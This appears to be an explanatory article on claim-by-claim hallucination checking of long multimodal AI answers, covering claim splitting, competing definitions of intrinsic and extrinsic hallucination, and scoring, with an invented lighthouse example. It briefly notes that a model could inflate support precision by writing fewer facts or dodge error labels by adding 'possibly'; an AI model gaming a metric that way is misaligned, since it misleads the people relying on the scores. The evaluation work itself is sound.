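# Checking long multimodal answers claim by claim: how unsupported and contradicted claims are found and scored

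## What a claim-level check does

Claim-level checking measures how well a long AI-written answer agrees with the evidence, meaning the images, passages or recordings it is checked against. A multimodal model, which takes images and sometimes audio or video as well as text, can now write pages about a scanned contract, a set of photographs or a recording, and some of its statements will be right and others wrong. The method splits the answer into claims, which are statements that can each be true or false on their own. It then compares each claim with the evidence and turns the results into a score.

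These errors are called hallucinations. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as any inconsistency between a model's output and either its input or established world knowledge. It adds that free-form answers are especially hard to evaluate because there is no fixed answer to compare them with.

### Why one verdict says little

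The simplest way to grade a long answer is to pass or fail it as a whole. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) grades answers about images this way. An answer passes only if it covers the essential facts on a human-written list and contains no contradiction. In one example, a description of an alphabet mural covers all four essential facts but fails because it says the artist's name is in white letters in a corner of the mural, when the name is in black letters below it. In another, the question asks for a butterfly's genus, and the answer fails because it gives the wrong one. The two failures count equally.

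The best model in Cheng and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed on 46.9% of the questions. That figure doesn't show whether its failures on the other 53.1% were minor, such as a mistake about a signature, or serious, such as naming the wrong butterfly. The separate rates they publish for coverage (67.7% for this model) and for freedom from contradiction (58.8%) help, but an answer with one contradiction still counts the same as an answer with ten.

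A lenient grader makes the opposite mistake and passes an answer that contains errors. In *Trust Before Fusion*, Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov (2026) had a model grade whole answers against reference text they trusted. One answer, a short biography of the American lottery winner William Post, received full marks despite getting several details wrong, including his birth date. They argue that whole-answer grading rewards a general match on the topic and can hide a local error in a long text.

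Long answers usually mix supported and unsupported facts, so a single verdict on the whole answer will be wrong about some of them. In *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), people split biographies written by ChatGPT into separate facts. The average biography had about 155 words and 34.7 facts, or 4.4 per sentence. Even a sentence is too large a unit for one verdict, since 40% of the sentences contained both supported and unsupported facts. The paper compares two biographies, one with 66.7% of its facts supported and the other with 10%. An all-or-nothing rule gives both a zero. Adding a label such as "partly supported" helps little, because annotators may disagree about when it applies. Checking each fact also showed that facts late in a biography were wrong more often than facts near its start, which an overall verdict could not have shown.

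*Seeing Through the MIRAGE* (Martin, Walden and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of judging articles that a system had written from videos. Annotators marked each article from 1 to 5 for overall quality, with factuality as one of the criteria. Annotators also compared the articles' claims with the videos, one by one. The two resulting rankings barely agreed, scoring 11.9 on Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings that here runs from −100 to 100. For one of the three raters, the agreement was slightly negative. The test covered only three versions of one system on ten topics, so the number is rough, but it gives little reason to trust an impression of quality as a measure of grounding.

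Automated graders also struggle with long reports. According to *TVIR* (2026), a test of systems that write illustrated research reports, language models are still unreliable when they must take in a long report and many figures at once, and the grading can itself introduce hallucinations. Smaller units seem to help. When Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OmniHallu*, removed the step that splits responses into claims, so that their checker judged whole responses, its macro-F1 fell by 6.6 to 7.9 points. Macro-F1 is an accuracy measure from 0 to 100 that gives sound and hallucinated claims equal weight. The responses were short, averaging 4.2 claims for an image and 5.6 for a video, so the result doesn't show how much splitting would help with an answer of several pages.

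### From biographies to mixed evidence

FActScore (May 2023) set the pattern that most later checkers follow. It splits a text into short facts, checks each one against a source such as Wikipedia, and reports the percentage that the source supports. In its main study, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. In November 2023, *FAITHSCORE* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2023) applied the same approach to free-form answers about images. Its checker picks out the descriptive parts of an answer, splits them into facts and tests each fact against the image. Earlier image tests had mostly looked for invented objects in captions.

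Both methods compare a claim with one source, but many current systems search a collection for relevant items and then write from several of them at once. In *RAG-Check* (January 2025), Mortaheb, Khojastepour and colleagues knew of no hallucination score for such answers when the retrieved items include several images, and built one. Later that year, Martin and colleagues extended claim-level checking to text, images, audio and video, and added a test of whether each cited source supports the claim. By September 2026, Yang and colleagues had a single checker for descriptions of images, video and audio, with macro-F1 of about 83, 77 and 74 respectively. They attribute part of the difference in scores to the tools, since the available audio models are much smaller than the vision models.

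The older methods remain in use. *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (2026) applies FaithScore's procedure, with newer models, to safety filters' explanations of their decisions about memes. *EAVer* (2026) continues the text-only line with a checker that decides when a claim needs a web search. A check can also cover less than the answer contains. In *Wyvern* (2026), Motetti, Guandalino and colleagues describe a system that writes technical reports with figures and tables, splits its own text into claims, and revises or deletes those without support. It compares the claims only with the text of its sources, and even its descriptions of the figures come from captions and surrounding prose.

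### An example in ten claims

In an invented example, a photo shows a lighthouse with a gull on the railing, two people on the gallery (the walkway around the lamp) and a plaque reading "Kell Point". A supplied passage says that Kell Point lighthouse is 31 metres tall and was automated in 1984. The question is "What is this building, how tall is it and when was it automated?"

A model replies: "This building is a lighthouse, Kell Point, and it is 31 metres tall. A gull sits on the railing. Kell Point was automated in 1974. Three people stand on the gallery. The harbour authority did the automation, which cost 40,000 pounds. Lighthouses warn ships. The Pharos of Alexandria dates from the third century BC."

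| No. | Claim | Verdict | Source of the verdict | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The building in the photo is a lighthouse. | Supported | Image | Relevant |
| 2 | The building in the photo is Kell Point. | Supported | Image | Relevant |
| 3 | The building in the photo is 31 metres tall. | Supported | Image and passage together | Relevant |
| 4 | A gull sits on the railing. | Supported | Image | Off-topic |
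| 5 | Kell Point was automated in 1974. | Contradicted | Passage | Relevant |
| 6 | Three people stand on the gallery. | Contradicted | Image | Off-topic |
| 7 | The harbour authority did the automation of Kell Point. | Unsupported | None (true in outside records) | Relevant |
| 8 | The automation of Kell Point cost 40,000 pounds. | Unsupported | None (false in outside records) | Relevant |
| 9 | Lighthouses warn ships. | Unsupported | None (true) | Off-topic |
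| 10 | The Pharos of Alexandria dates from the third century BC. | Unsupported | None (true) | Off-topic |

A claim is supported if the evidence shows it to be true. Claim 3 needs both pieces of evidence because the plaque links the building to a name, and the passage links the name to a height.

A contradicted claim, which the evidence shows to be false, is called an intrinsic hallucination. An unsupported claim, which the evidence neither supports nor contradicts, is called an extrinsic hallucination, whether or not it is true. Both terms come from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), which studied machine-written summaries. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) records these meanings as standard, but a rival scheme, HalluLens, defines both terms differently, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026)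 explains.

"Lighthouses warn ships" counts as a kind of hallucination because the verdict depends on the evidence, and neither the photo nor the passage deals with what lighthouses are for. Min and colleagues made the same choice for text by asking whether a chosen source supports a fact, rather than whether the fact is true everywhere. As a result, claim 7, which is true, and claim 8, which is false, receive the same verdict. Only a search of outside records can tell them apart.

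Many checkers use just two labels. Min and colleagues use "supported" and "not supported", and *EAVer* uses a similar pair. With two labels, the wrong date in claim 5 gets the same label as the correct detail in claim 7. *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026), a system for fact-checking statements that circulate with images, separates refuted claims from claims with too little evidence, and has a fourth verdict for conflicting evidence.

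A claim's relevance is separate from its verdict. Off-topic filler is material that does not help answer the question. Claims 4, 6, 9 and 10 are filler, and they include examples of all three verdicts.

### The steps in order

The checker is the whole system that produces such a table, and the judge is the model within it that compares a claim with the evidence. A verdict can be wrong even when the judge works correctly, because an earlier step may have garbled the claim.

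The check first splits the answer into claims. The reply about Kell Point has seven sentences and ten claims, three of them in its opening sentence. Each claim must be self-contained, meaning that a reader can understand it without the rest of the answer, so "it is 31 metres tall" becomes "the building in the photo is 31 metres tall". *IntroConformal* (2026) gives instructions typical of current practice: each claim must state one fact, leave no pronoun unresolved, and add no inferences to the original statement.

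Next, the checker sets aside claims that should not count for or against the answer's grounding. Min and colleagues set aside material unrelated to the request. In their study, 14.8% of the labels for PerplexityAI were "irrelevant", often because the system had copied search results that had little to do with the person in question. Mortaheb and colleagues set aside opinions and guesses, which no image can confirm. The Kell Point reply contains no opinions, so the checker sets aside only its four off-topic claims.

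In the third step, the judge compares each claim with the evidence and gives a verdict. It needs all the evidence. With only the passage, it would find no support for claims 1 to 4 and no grounds to reject claim 6, since all five depend on the photo. With only the photo, it could confirm the lighthouse, the name and the gull and count the people, but it would mark the height and the date as unsupported. The reply is the same in both checks, so blaming the model for inventing the height after the photo-only check would be misattribution, which means assigning an error or a claim to the wrong source or cause.

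The fourth step, scoring, reduces the verdicts to numbers. Support precision is the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. Coverage is the share of the facts a good answer needs that the answer states correctly. Either measure is easy to inflate when used alone. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can raise its score on their precision measure by writing fewer facts. For example, a reply consisting only of "This is a lighthouse" would have perfect support precision but leave two of the three parts of the question unanswered.

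The last step is validation, which compares the checker's labels with labels people give the same claims. A false alarm is a sound claim that the checker marks as an error. A miss is an error that it marks as sound. Some error is normal. In tests by Jing and colleagues, the best judge got about 85% of individual facts right. The labels have to be compared claim by claim because errors can cancel out in a total. Suppose the judge overlooks the gull and counts three people on the gallery. It then raises a false alarm on claim 4 and misses the error in claim 6, but it still counts four supported claims.

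## Deciding what counts as an error

Claim 7 in the lighthouse reply, the true statement that the harbour authority did the automation, counted as an extrinsic hallucination. Under other published definitions, it can be an intrinsic hallucination or not a hallucination. The same answers can therefore get different scores under different definitions, so whoever runs a check has to choose a definition before labelling any claims.

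### Two tests against the source

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, by Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, sorts errors in one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles by where the material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the article, and an extrinsic hallucination adds material from elsewhere. One system wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which is an intrinsic error because the article mentions both Khan and the office of mayor but doesn't confirm that he had held it. Another system called the politician Zac Goldsmith "Nigel Goldsmith", which is extrinsic because the name Nigel isn't in the article.

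*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) kept the two terms but changed the test that separates them. The new test is whether the source contradicts the claim or neither confirms nor contradicts it, which is also how the claims in the lighthouse reply were judged.

The two tests can give different results. "Nigel" is extrinsic under Maynez and colleagues' test because it is new material, but intrinsic under Ji and colleagues' test because the article gives a different first name. The reverse can also happen. Maynez and colleagues imagine an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting the two. If a journalist writes "President Obama", they class the phrase as an intrinsic hallucination because both parts come from the article. Under Ji and colleagues' test it cannot be intrinsic, because the phrase is true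 and the article does not contradict it.

A claim can count as a hallucination under either test and still be true. Ji and colleagues use "faithfulness" for agreement with the source and "factuality" for agreement with world knowledge. They accept that adding true information that isn't in the source can make a text more informative, but they report that most researchers still treat such additions with caution because they can't be checked against the source.

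### How often additions are true

Maynez and colleagues had three annotators read four systems' summaries of 500 articles, along with summaries written by BBC journalists. They counted a summary as containing a type of hallucination only if all three annotators marked at least one word as that type. Intrinsic hallucinations appeared in 16.9% to 19.9% of each system's summaries, and extrinsic ones in 63.3% to 71.5%. The journalists' summaries contained intrinsic hallucinations less often (7.4%) but extrinsic ones more often (73.1%), because the journalists often added true background that the article left out.

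Annotators then checked the systems' hallucinated summaries against outside sources such as Wikipedia. The paper reports that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. That figure probably overstates how many of the additions were false, because annotators judged each summary as a whole. In one example from the paper, a system correctly adds that a London election took place in 2016 but misnames the candidate as Zac Goldwin, so the whole summary is marked wrong, including the correct date.

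A smaller unit gives a very different result. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) labelled 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 summaries that BART, a newer system, generated from articles in the same BBC collection.

| Label | Share of items |
|---|---|
| Follows from the article | 67.69% |
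| Not in the article, but true | 15.54% |
| Not in the article, and labelled non-factual | 14.83% |
| Misuses material from the article (intrinsic) | 1.94% |

Slightly more than half of the additions were true (441 of 862). The real share may be higher, because annotators labelled an item non-factual when they could neither prove nor disprove it. One true addition gave the title and first name of Jean-Claude Juncker, whom the article called only "Mr Juncker". Cao and colleagues argue that such additions help readers and should not count against a system.

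Both studies used systems that wrote single sentences and are now far out of date, so neither rate applies to a current multimodal model. But they show that "extrinsic" does not reliably mean "false".

### A definition based on training data

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines an extrinsic hallucination as one that is inconsistent with the model's training data. It defines an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the input or that the input does not support. Ziwei Ji, first author on the 2022 survey, also co-wrote this paper.

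One definition separates hallucination from factual error. Suppose a model's training data end in September 2023, and a user asks in late 2024 when the latest Summer Olympics took place. If the model answers that they were in Tokyo in 2021, it is wrong but not hallucinating, because the answer matches its training data. If the user instead supplies a document that says the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is true but is an intrinsic hallucination, because it contradicts the document.

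Claim 7 can get three different labels under this scheme. If the user supplies the photo and passage and asks for an answer based on them, the claim is an intrinsic hallucination, because the input does not support it. If the user supplies no evidence, the claim is not a hallucination when the training data include the harbour authority's records, but it is an extrinsic hallucination when they contain nothing of the kind. Bang and colleagues add that the input can neither support nor refute an extrinsic hallucination, so the two definitions overlap when the input and the training data both lack the fact.

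The definition from Bang and colleagues suits people who build models. If a model invents a bookstore, it may be unable to recognise the limits of what it has learned, and training it to decline such questions could help. If it gives an outdated answer about the Olympics, it needs newer information instead. But the definition is hard to apply to any given answer, because few people outside the developer can inspect the training data. Even Bang and colleagues work around this by assuming that advanced models have trained on Wikipedia and by asking about things that do not exist. The test from Ji and colleagues is more practical for someone checking a report against a contract and some photographs, because that person has the evidence at hand.

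### The pair in images and video

Researchers working on images and video have their own versions of the pair. *Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces MHaluBench, a set of 620 examples for testing checkers, and uses two categories of hallucination. Modality-conflicting hallucination is output that conflicts with an input of another kind, such as a description that gets the colour of an athlete's uniform wrong. Fact-conflicting hallucination is output that contradicts established knowledge.

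Both categories are contradictions, so there is no category for a claim that the image neither supports nor contradicts. Annotators labelled a claim "hallucinatory" if it conflicted with the image or with world knowledge, and "non-hallucinatory" otherwise. A true detail that the image doesn't show therefore counts as non-hallucinatory, and a private detail that nobody can look up apparently would too, because it conflicts with neither. UniHD, the checker published with the benchmark, uses a slightly different rule, judging each claim by how much the evidence supports it.

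*VideoHallucer*, a 2024 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, applies the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" to video. According to *CounterVid* (2026), an intrinsic hallucination misdescribes something in the video, such as the order of events, and an extrinsic one makes up content that the video does not contain. *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (2026) lists five categories in the benchmark, including two extrinsic ones, factual and non-factual. One item in the factual group asks whether, based on a cooking video, one should fill the taco shells and add sour cream, cheese and lettuce. The correct answer is no because the video leaves this step out, even though it is a normal way to make tacos.

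This division is closer to Maynez and colleagues' than to Ji and colleagues' later test, and the difference matters more for pictures than for text. A photo that shows the whole gallery and no dog contradicts "a dog lies on the gallery", while a passage that doesn't mention a dog leaves open whether there was one. The invented dog is therefore intrinsic under Ji and colleagues' test and extrinsic under VideoHallucer's. The table applies the three schemes to four claims about the lighthouse.

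| Claim | Ji and colleagues | MHaluBench | VideoHallucer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people stand on the gallery (the photo shows two). | Intrinsic | Modality-conflicting | Intrinsic |
| A dog lies on the gallery (the photo shows none). | Intrinsic | Modality-conflicting | Extrinsic |
| The harbour authority did the automation (true, but not in the evidence). | Extrinsic | Non-hallucinatory | Extrinsic |
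| The automation cost 40,000 pounds (false, and not in the evidence). | Extrinsic | Fact-conflicting | Extrinsic |

An "extrinsic rate" from VideoHallucer is therefore not comparable with one from a check that uses the later test.

### Which material is the source

The meaning of "source" also varies by task. According to Ji and colleagues, it means the article in summarization, a table or other data when a system turns data into text, and the earlier conversation or supplied background in dialogue. They found no settled definition for question answering, where much of the work used world knowledge as the source. *VMDT* (2025), which tests video models, defines both kinds of hallucination against the prompt, which is text for a model that makes videos from descriptions.

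When a user supplies an image, a passage and a question, the image and the passage are the evidence. The question doesn't count as evidence because it may assume something false. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which a French question asks what the black sheep in a photo is doing, and the model replies that it is grazing. All three annotators marked "black sheep" as an invention, the label for things not in the image. If they had treated the question as evidence, "black sheep" would have counted as supported.

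Users sometimes include information in a question, for example "I took this photo in Thailand". A check can accept such statements as evidence, but the people running it should decide this beforehand and list the statements with the passage.

### Hard cases

Mickus and colleagues (August 2026) published the full instructions for their annotators. Their dataset contains 18,400 answers by five models and 1,600 human-written answers with deliberate mistakes, in four languages. Three people checked nearly every answer against its image. They had to mark anything the image did not support, including any detail "more specific than it should be", using as few characters as possible for each mark.

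**True claims missing from the evidence.** Mickus and colleagues generally treat new factual information as a hallucination if the image cannot verify it, even if it is true. Under this rule, claim 7 about the harbour authority is an error.

A detail counts as an error if it is more specific than the image supports. For example, "This is a beach in Thailand" is a hallucination if the photo shows an ordinary tropical beach. In "This restaurant serves Mexican food", annotators mark only the word "Mexican" if nothing in the picture points to that cuisine. A claim-level check gives the whole claim one label, so the supported part, that the place is a restaurant, gets its own verdict only if it is a separate claim.

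A claim is acceptable if it is a reasonable inference from the picture. "This is a street in Paris" is acceptable if the Eiffel Tower stands in the background, and "He looks sad because he lost his job" is acceptable if the man looks sad and the picture shows a termination notice and a box of office belongings. Text checkers have long made the same allowance. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes a summary that correctly mentions three fugitives, although the article never uses the word "three".

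It is hard to decide how much outside knowledge an inference may use. The Paris example depends on knowing where the Eiffel Tower is, and Maynez and colleagues disallowed a similar inference when they counted "President Obama" as a hallucination. A workable rule is to allow knowledge that nearly every reader shares and reject anything that would need a search. Some cases will still be hard to decide. In their instructions, Mickus and colleagues accept "The man is a teacher" if the man is standing in front of a classroom of students, although a visiting speaker might stand there too.

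Annotators were instructed to leave a hedging phrase such as "it might be" unmarked and to judge the claim behind it. "This might be a beach in Thailand" is therefore an error whenever "This is a beach in Thailand" would be. The rule in the paper's main text is slightly different. It says annotators should not mark expressions of uncertainty, because they are desirable behaviour. A reader could take this to excuse the whole hedged claim. The checker built by Mortaheb and colleagues comes close to that reading, since it sets guesses aside.

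The annotators' version is safer for scoring, because otherwise a model could avoid every error label by adding "possibly". But it gives no credit for hedges that reflect real uncertainty. A separate mark for hedged claims would record the hedge without changing the label. The statement "the photo does not show when the lighthouse was automated" is different because it is a claim about the evidence, and the photo supports it.

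**An image and a passage can disagree.** Suppose the plaque at Kell Point also gave the height as 29 metres, while the passage said 31. Each figure would have one source for it and one against it. If the user's instructions put one source first, the check should follow that source. Otherwise, a claim that gives only one figure needs its own label, because calling it supported or contradicted would hide the conflict. A reply that reports both figures and names their sources is supported. How judges behave when sources conflict is a separate problem, discussed later under mixed evidence.

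**A request for invention.** If a user asks for a ghost story set in the lighthouse, a drowned keeper on the stairs is not a mistake. Long, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *VOPE*, tested eight models on 5,000 photographs, asking for captions, inferences that go beyond the picture, and stories. They listed the objects in each answer and then asked the same model whether each object was in the image. There are four possible results:

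| | Object is in the image | Object is not in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Model says it is there | Correct description | Hallucination in description |
| Model says it is not there | Hallucination in imagination | Correct imagination |

Long and colleagues calculate an error rate for each row. When Qwen2.5-VL wrote stories, 7.3% of the objects it said were in the image were absent, and 35.8% of the objects it said were absent were in the image. An older measure, CHAIR, counts every object the model mentions that is not in the image as a hallucination. Its results were similar to the first rate for captions but much higher for stories, because it penalised inventions the user had asked for.

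The second rate is of little use in a claim-level check because it concerns objects that were in both the photo and the story. The error is in the model's later denial, not in the story. Long and colleagues' method also requires questioning the model again, but many checkers have only the finished answer. These checkers can still skip clearly fictional parts and test any sentence presented as a description of the picture.

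### How strict to be

The strict rule counts every unsupported addition as a hallucination. Its main advantage is protecting readers who have only the evidence and so cannot tell true additions from false ones. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract expects every statement to come from the contract, so even a true addition is a surprise. The rule also keeps checking manageable because people can judge claims from the evidence without searching the web.

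In the study by Maynez and colleagues, only 23.1% of the BBC journalists' summaries were free of hallucinations, compared with 26.9% for the best system. A strict score would therefore rank the journalists below a 2020 model, mainly because they added background. A system trained to raise that score would learn to leave out useful context. Strict scoring also makes little sense when a user sends a photo of a building and asks about its history, because almost every good answer would go beyond the photo.

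Strict rules do not guarantee agreement either. In Mickus and colleagues' study, annotators' agreement on whether an answer contained any hallucination was 0.41 for randomly chosen model answers and 0.57 for human-written ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Chen, Wang and colleagues reported 0.822 on a related measure with their narrower rule about conflicts, but their annotators judged separate claims, which may be easier than searching a whole answer for errors.

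The judge model and the human annotators need to use the same definition of an error. Mickus and colleagues told annotators to mark anything the image did not support, but their prompt for the judge, Gemma 3, defined a hallucination as information that contradicts the image. The judge agreed with at least one annotator on 66.4% of the human-written answers and on 45.9% to 57.4% of the answers from the five models, depending on the model. Some of the disagreement may come from the difference in definitions rather than from how the judge read the images.

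The best compromise is to keep the strict label and separately record whether the claim is true outside the source. The same labels can then be used to check a contract, where every extrinsic claim may count as an error, and an answer to a history question, where the true ones may be excused. The tests in the table below are applied from top to bottom, and a claim takes the label of the first test it meets. Hedges are removed before testing, and relevance is judged separately.

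| Test | Example | Label | True in outside records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The user asked for invention, and the claim is part of it. | "A drowned keeper climbs the stairs", in a ghost story | Requested invention (not scored) | Not applicable |
| 2. One source supports the claim, another contradicts it, and neither has priority. | "The lighthouse is 31 metres tall", if the plaque says 29 and the passage 31 | Conflicting evidence | Unknown until someone checks |
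| 3. The evidence contradicts the claim. | "Kell Point was automated in 1974" | Intrinsic hallucination | No |
| | "There may be three people on the gallery" | Intrinsic hallucination | No |
| | "The 2024 Olympics took place in Paris", if the document says Mars | Intrinsic hallucination | Yes |
| 4. The evidence supports the claim, directly or with common knowledge. | "The building in the photo is 31 metres tall" | Supported | Yes |
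| | "This is a street in Paris", with the Eiffel Tower in view | Supported | Yes |
| 5. None of the above applies. | "The harbour authority did the automation" | Extrinsic hallucination | Yes |
| | "The automation cost 40,000 pounds" | Extrinsic hallucination | No |
| | "This is a beach in Thailand", with no sign of the country | Extrinsic hallucination | Unknown until someone checks |

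## Splitting the answer into claims

Each verdict applies to one claim, and the splitter, usually a prompted language model, decides where each claim begins and ends. Those decisions change the score. The lighthouse reply's support precision can range from 25% to 54% depending on how the splitter divides it, even though the same two claims are contradicted every time.

The splitter drops sentences that contain no checkable claims, divides the rest into claims, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, and removes duplicates.

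### Sentences with nothing to check

Long answers contain remarks such as "I hope this helps", which no evidence could confirm or refute. FaithScore, a 2023 checker for answers about images from Jing and colleagues, first filters these out. It splits the answer at punctuation marks and has ChatGPT label each piece as descriptive if it objectively describes what the image shows, or analytical if it interprets the image or adds general knowledge. Only the descriptive pieces go on to the next step, which excludes nearly half the pieces in the annotated answers. ChatGPT's labels matched the majority human label for 90.7% of 1,382 pieces, compared with about 70% for LLaMA-7B, a small open model.

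The filter discards some claims that could be checked. In one example, it keeps "The image features a white bird" as descriptive but drops "which is likely a swan" as analytical, so if the bird is a goose, the mistake never reaches the judge. In the lighthouse reply, the filter would probably keep only claims 1, 2, 4 and 6, because a photo doesn't show dates or costs and rarely shows a height. Three of those four are supported, so the reply would score 75%. That score is fair for a test of image description, which is what Jing and colleagues built, but it leaves out the wrong automation date. A check that also uses a passage as evidence needs a filter that keeps more kinds of claims.

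RAG-Check, the 2025 system from Mortaheb and colleagues, labels statements "objective" or "subjective" and scores only the objective ones. It labels a statement subjective if it contains a word or phrase from a list that includes "might", "believe", "it seems", "important", "some", "many" and "usually". Mortaheb and colleagues chose the word list over GPT-3.5 because it agreed better with human labels. The list also takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but applied literally it would throw out "Some people stand on the gallery", which anyone can check against the photo.

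Newer models still make mistakes in this sorting. In *DEER* (2026), Han, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini sort claims from long text reports by whether outside sources could verify them. Both scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 on F1, which penalises wrong inclusions as well as omissions.

Splitting sentences into claims before filtering out the uncheckable ones is safer, and Mortaheb and colleagues use this order. "The charming lighthouse is 31 metres tall" contains an opinion and a height, and a filter that works on whole sentences must keep or drop both. Before splitting, the checker should drop only sentences with no checkable part.

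### How finely to split

FaithScore divides descriptive pieces into atomic facts of five kinds: entities (a thing exists), relations between things, colours, counts and other attributes. A caption about a red velvet couch with a cat lying on it gives five facts: there is a couch, there is a cat, the cat is lying on the couch, the couch is red, and the couch is velvet.

Such small pieces help diagnose a model's errors. Jing and colleagues could compare models on colours or counts separately, and a wrong count doesn't affect the verdict on a correct colour. But the method also produces many statements that a model is unlikely to get wrong. One description of people on a dirt road, which scores 80%, is split into 15 facts, eight of which are only claims that something exists, such as "There are others".

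The same padding can raise the score of the lighthouse reply. Claim 6 is that three people stand on the gallery, but the photo shows two. A very fine splitter turns this claim into "there are people", "people stand on the gallery" and "there are three people". The photo supports the first two, so support precision rises from 4 of 10 to 6 of 12 although the answer is unchanged. In general, if a splitter splits a wrong claim into *k* pieces and only one of them is wrong, a score of *s* out of *n* becomes (*s* + *k* − 1) out of (*n* + *k* − 1).

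| What the splitter does | Supported | Contradicted | Unsupported | Support precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the opening sentence as one claim | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Writes the original ten claims | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Breaks the gallery claim into three | 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Adds "Kell Point was automated" three times | 7 | 2 | 4 | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Adds "Kell Point was automated" once | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 of 11 (45%) |

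Fine splitting can also hide an error. Suppose the photo showed a third person on the path below the tower. The photo would then support all three pieces, including "There are three people," but the original claim would still be false because only two people are on the gallery.

When a model invents an object, finer splitting lowers the score instead. If the reply added "A brown dog sleeps on the gallery" and the photo showed no dog, counting that sentence as one claim would lower support precision to 4 of 11, or 36%. Splitting it into four claims (there is a dog, it is brown, it is asleep, it is on the gallery) would lower precision to 4 of 14, or 29%. Very fine splitting therefore reduces the penalty for miscounting real things and increases the penalty for inventing them.

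A claim that contains several details can hide a wrong one, just as a single verdict on a whole answer can. For example, "Kell Point is a 31-metre lighthouse that was automated in 1974" gives the right height but the wrong date. If it is checked as one claim, a strict judge gives no credit for the height, and a lenient judge accepts the wrong date.

The size of the unit can change which model scores higher. Jing and colleagues also calculated a stricter score, in which a descriptive piece fails if any fact in it is wrong. On their larger test set, the model LLaVA scored higher than mPLUG-Owl on single facts (83.6% to 71.7%) but lower on whole pieces (70.4% to 72.9%).

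No single splitter is best for every job. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a small model trained to split text for one particular judge. The model had the best average over six test settings, but other splitters beat it in some of them, and it worked best with the judge it was trained for.

A workable rule is that the claims taken from a sentence should together preserve its full meaning, and no claim should follow from another. Splitting "three people stand on the gallery" into "there are three people" and "people stand on the gallery" breaks the first part of the rule, because the fact that all three are on the gallery is lost. Keeping "there are people" alongside the full claim breaks the second part, because the full claim already implies it. Whatever the rule, a comparison between models needs the same splitter and settings for all of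 them.

### Making each claim stand alone

The prompt from Mortaheb and colleagues makes each claim self-contained by replacing pronouns and words such as "this" and "his" with what they refer to. In a response about a red desk, "It is made of wood" becomes "The desk is made of wood". A claim should also keep any mention of a particular image, because their checker then compares the claim with only that image.

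When the splitter leaves a pronoun unresolved, a sound claim can appear to contradict the source. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) identify unresolved pronouns as the main bottleneck in HallDetect, the text checker they describe in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*.

Adding too much context to a claim can also distort the score. If the splitter writes "The lighthouse at Kell Point, automated in 1974, is 31 metres tall" and the date is wrong, a correct claim about height is marked wrong, and the date error counts twice, here and in the separate claim about the date. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) discusses this conflict between isolating a fact and restoring its context. One solution it cites is to keep the claim short and show the judge the surrounding text.

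When the evidence includes both images and text, the subject of a claim also affects what the judge must check. To check "The building in the photo is 31 metres tall", the judge has to connect the photo with the passage, while "Kell Point is 31 metres tall" needs only the passage. If the model had misread the plaque and the photo showed a different lighthouse, the passage would still support the claim about Kell Point but not the one about the building in the photo. The splitter should therefore keep the answer's reference to the pictured building and put the name in a separate claim.

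### Copying or rewriting

Any rewriting by the splitter can change what the model claimed. Oukelmoun and colleagues instruct theirs to copy claims exactly, however implausible, because it might otherwise silently correct an error. For instance, a splitter might use its own knowledge to change the year Kell Point was automated from "1974" to "1984". The passage would then support the claim, and the judge would miss the model's error.

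Exact copying can conflict with the same prompt's instruction to produce standalone sentences, because a sentence with an unexplained pronoun must be reworded to stand alone. Copying can also leave several details in a single claim. In the paper's worked example, "The council approved a $4.2 million plan to extend the light-rail line" remains one claim, although the decision, the sum and the purpose could each be wrong.

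The best compromise is for the splitter to replace pronouns, repeat a shared subject, and copy everything else. Copying matters most for numbers, names and negations, and hedges should stay until someone has recorded them. A simple program can then check that every number and name in a claim also appears in the answer.

### Removing duplicates

Splitters often list the same claim more than once. Given a sentence about two black suitcases, FaithScore's splitter lists "There are two suitcases" twice. From another sentence it produces both "The skateboard is positioned on a ramp" and "The skateboard is on a ramp". Jing and colleagues asked their annotators to delete such repeats, but the automatic procedure has no step that removes them.

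Repeated claims give some facts extra weight. Claims 5, 7 and 8 all assume that Kell Point was automated, so a splitter might extract that fact from each. The passage supports it, so the three copies would raise the score to 7 of 13. Removing two of them lowers it to 5 of 11. The last copy still inflates the score and should also be removed, because it follows from claim 5.

Finding duplicates requires comparing what claims mean, not only how they are worded. The two skateboard claims are worded differently but mean the same thing, while "automated in 1974" and "automated in 1984" differ by one character and contradict each other. If an answer gives both dates, the list of claims should include both. If it gives the same wrong date on two pages, one claim is enough, with a note of both places.

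### Lost and invented claims

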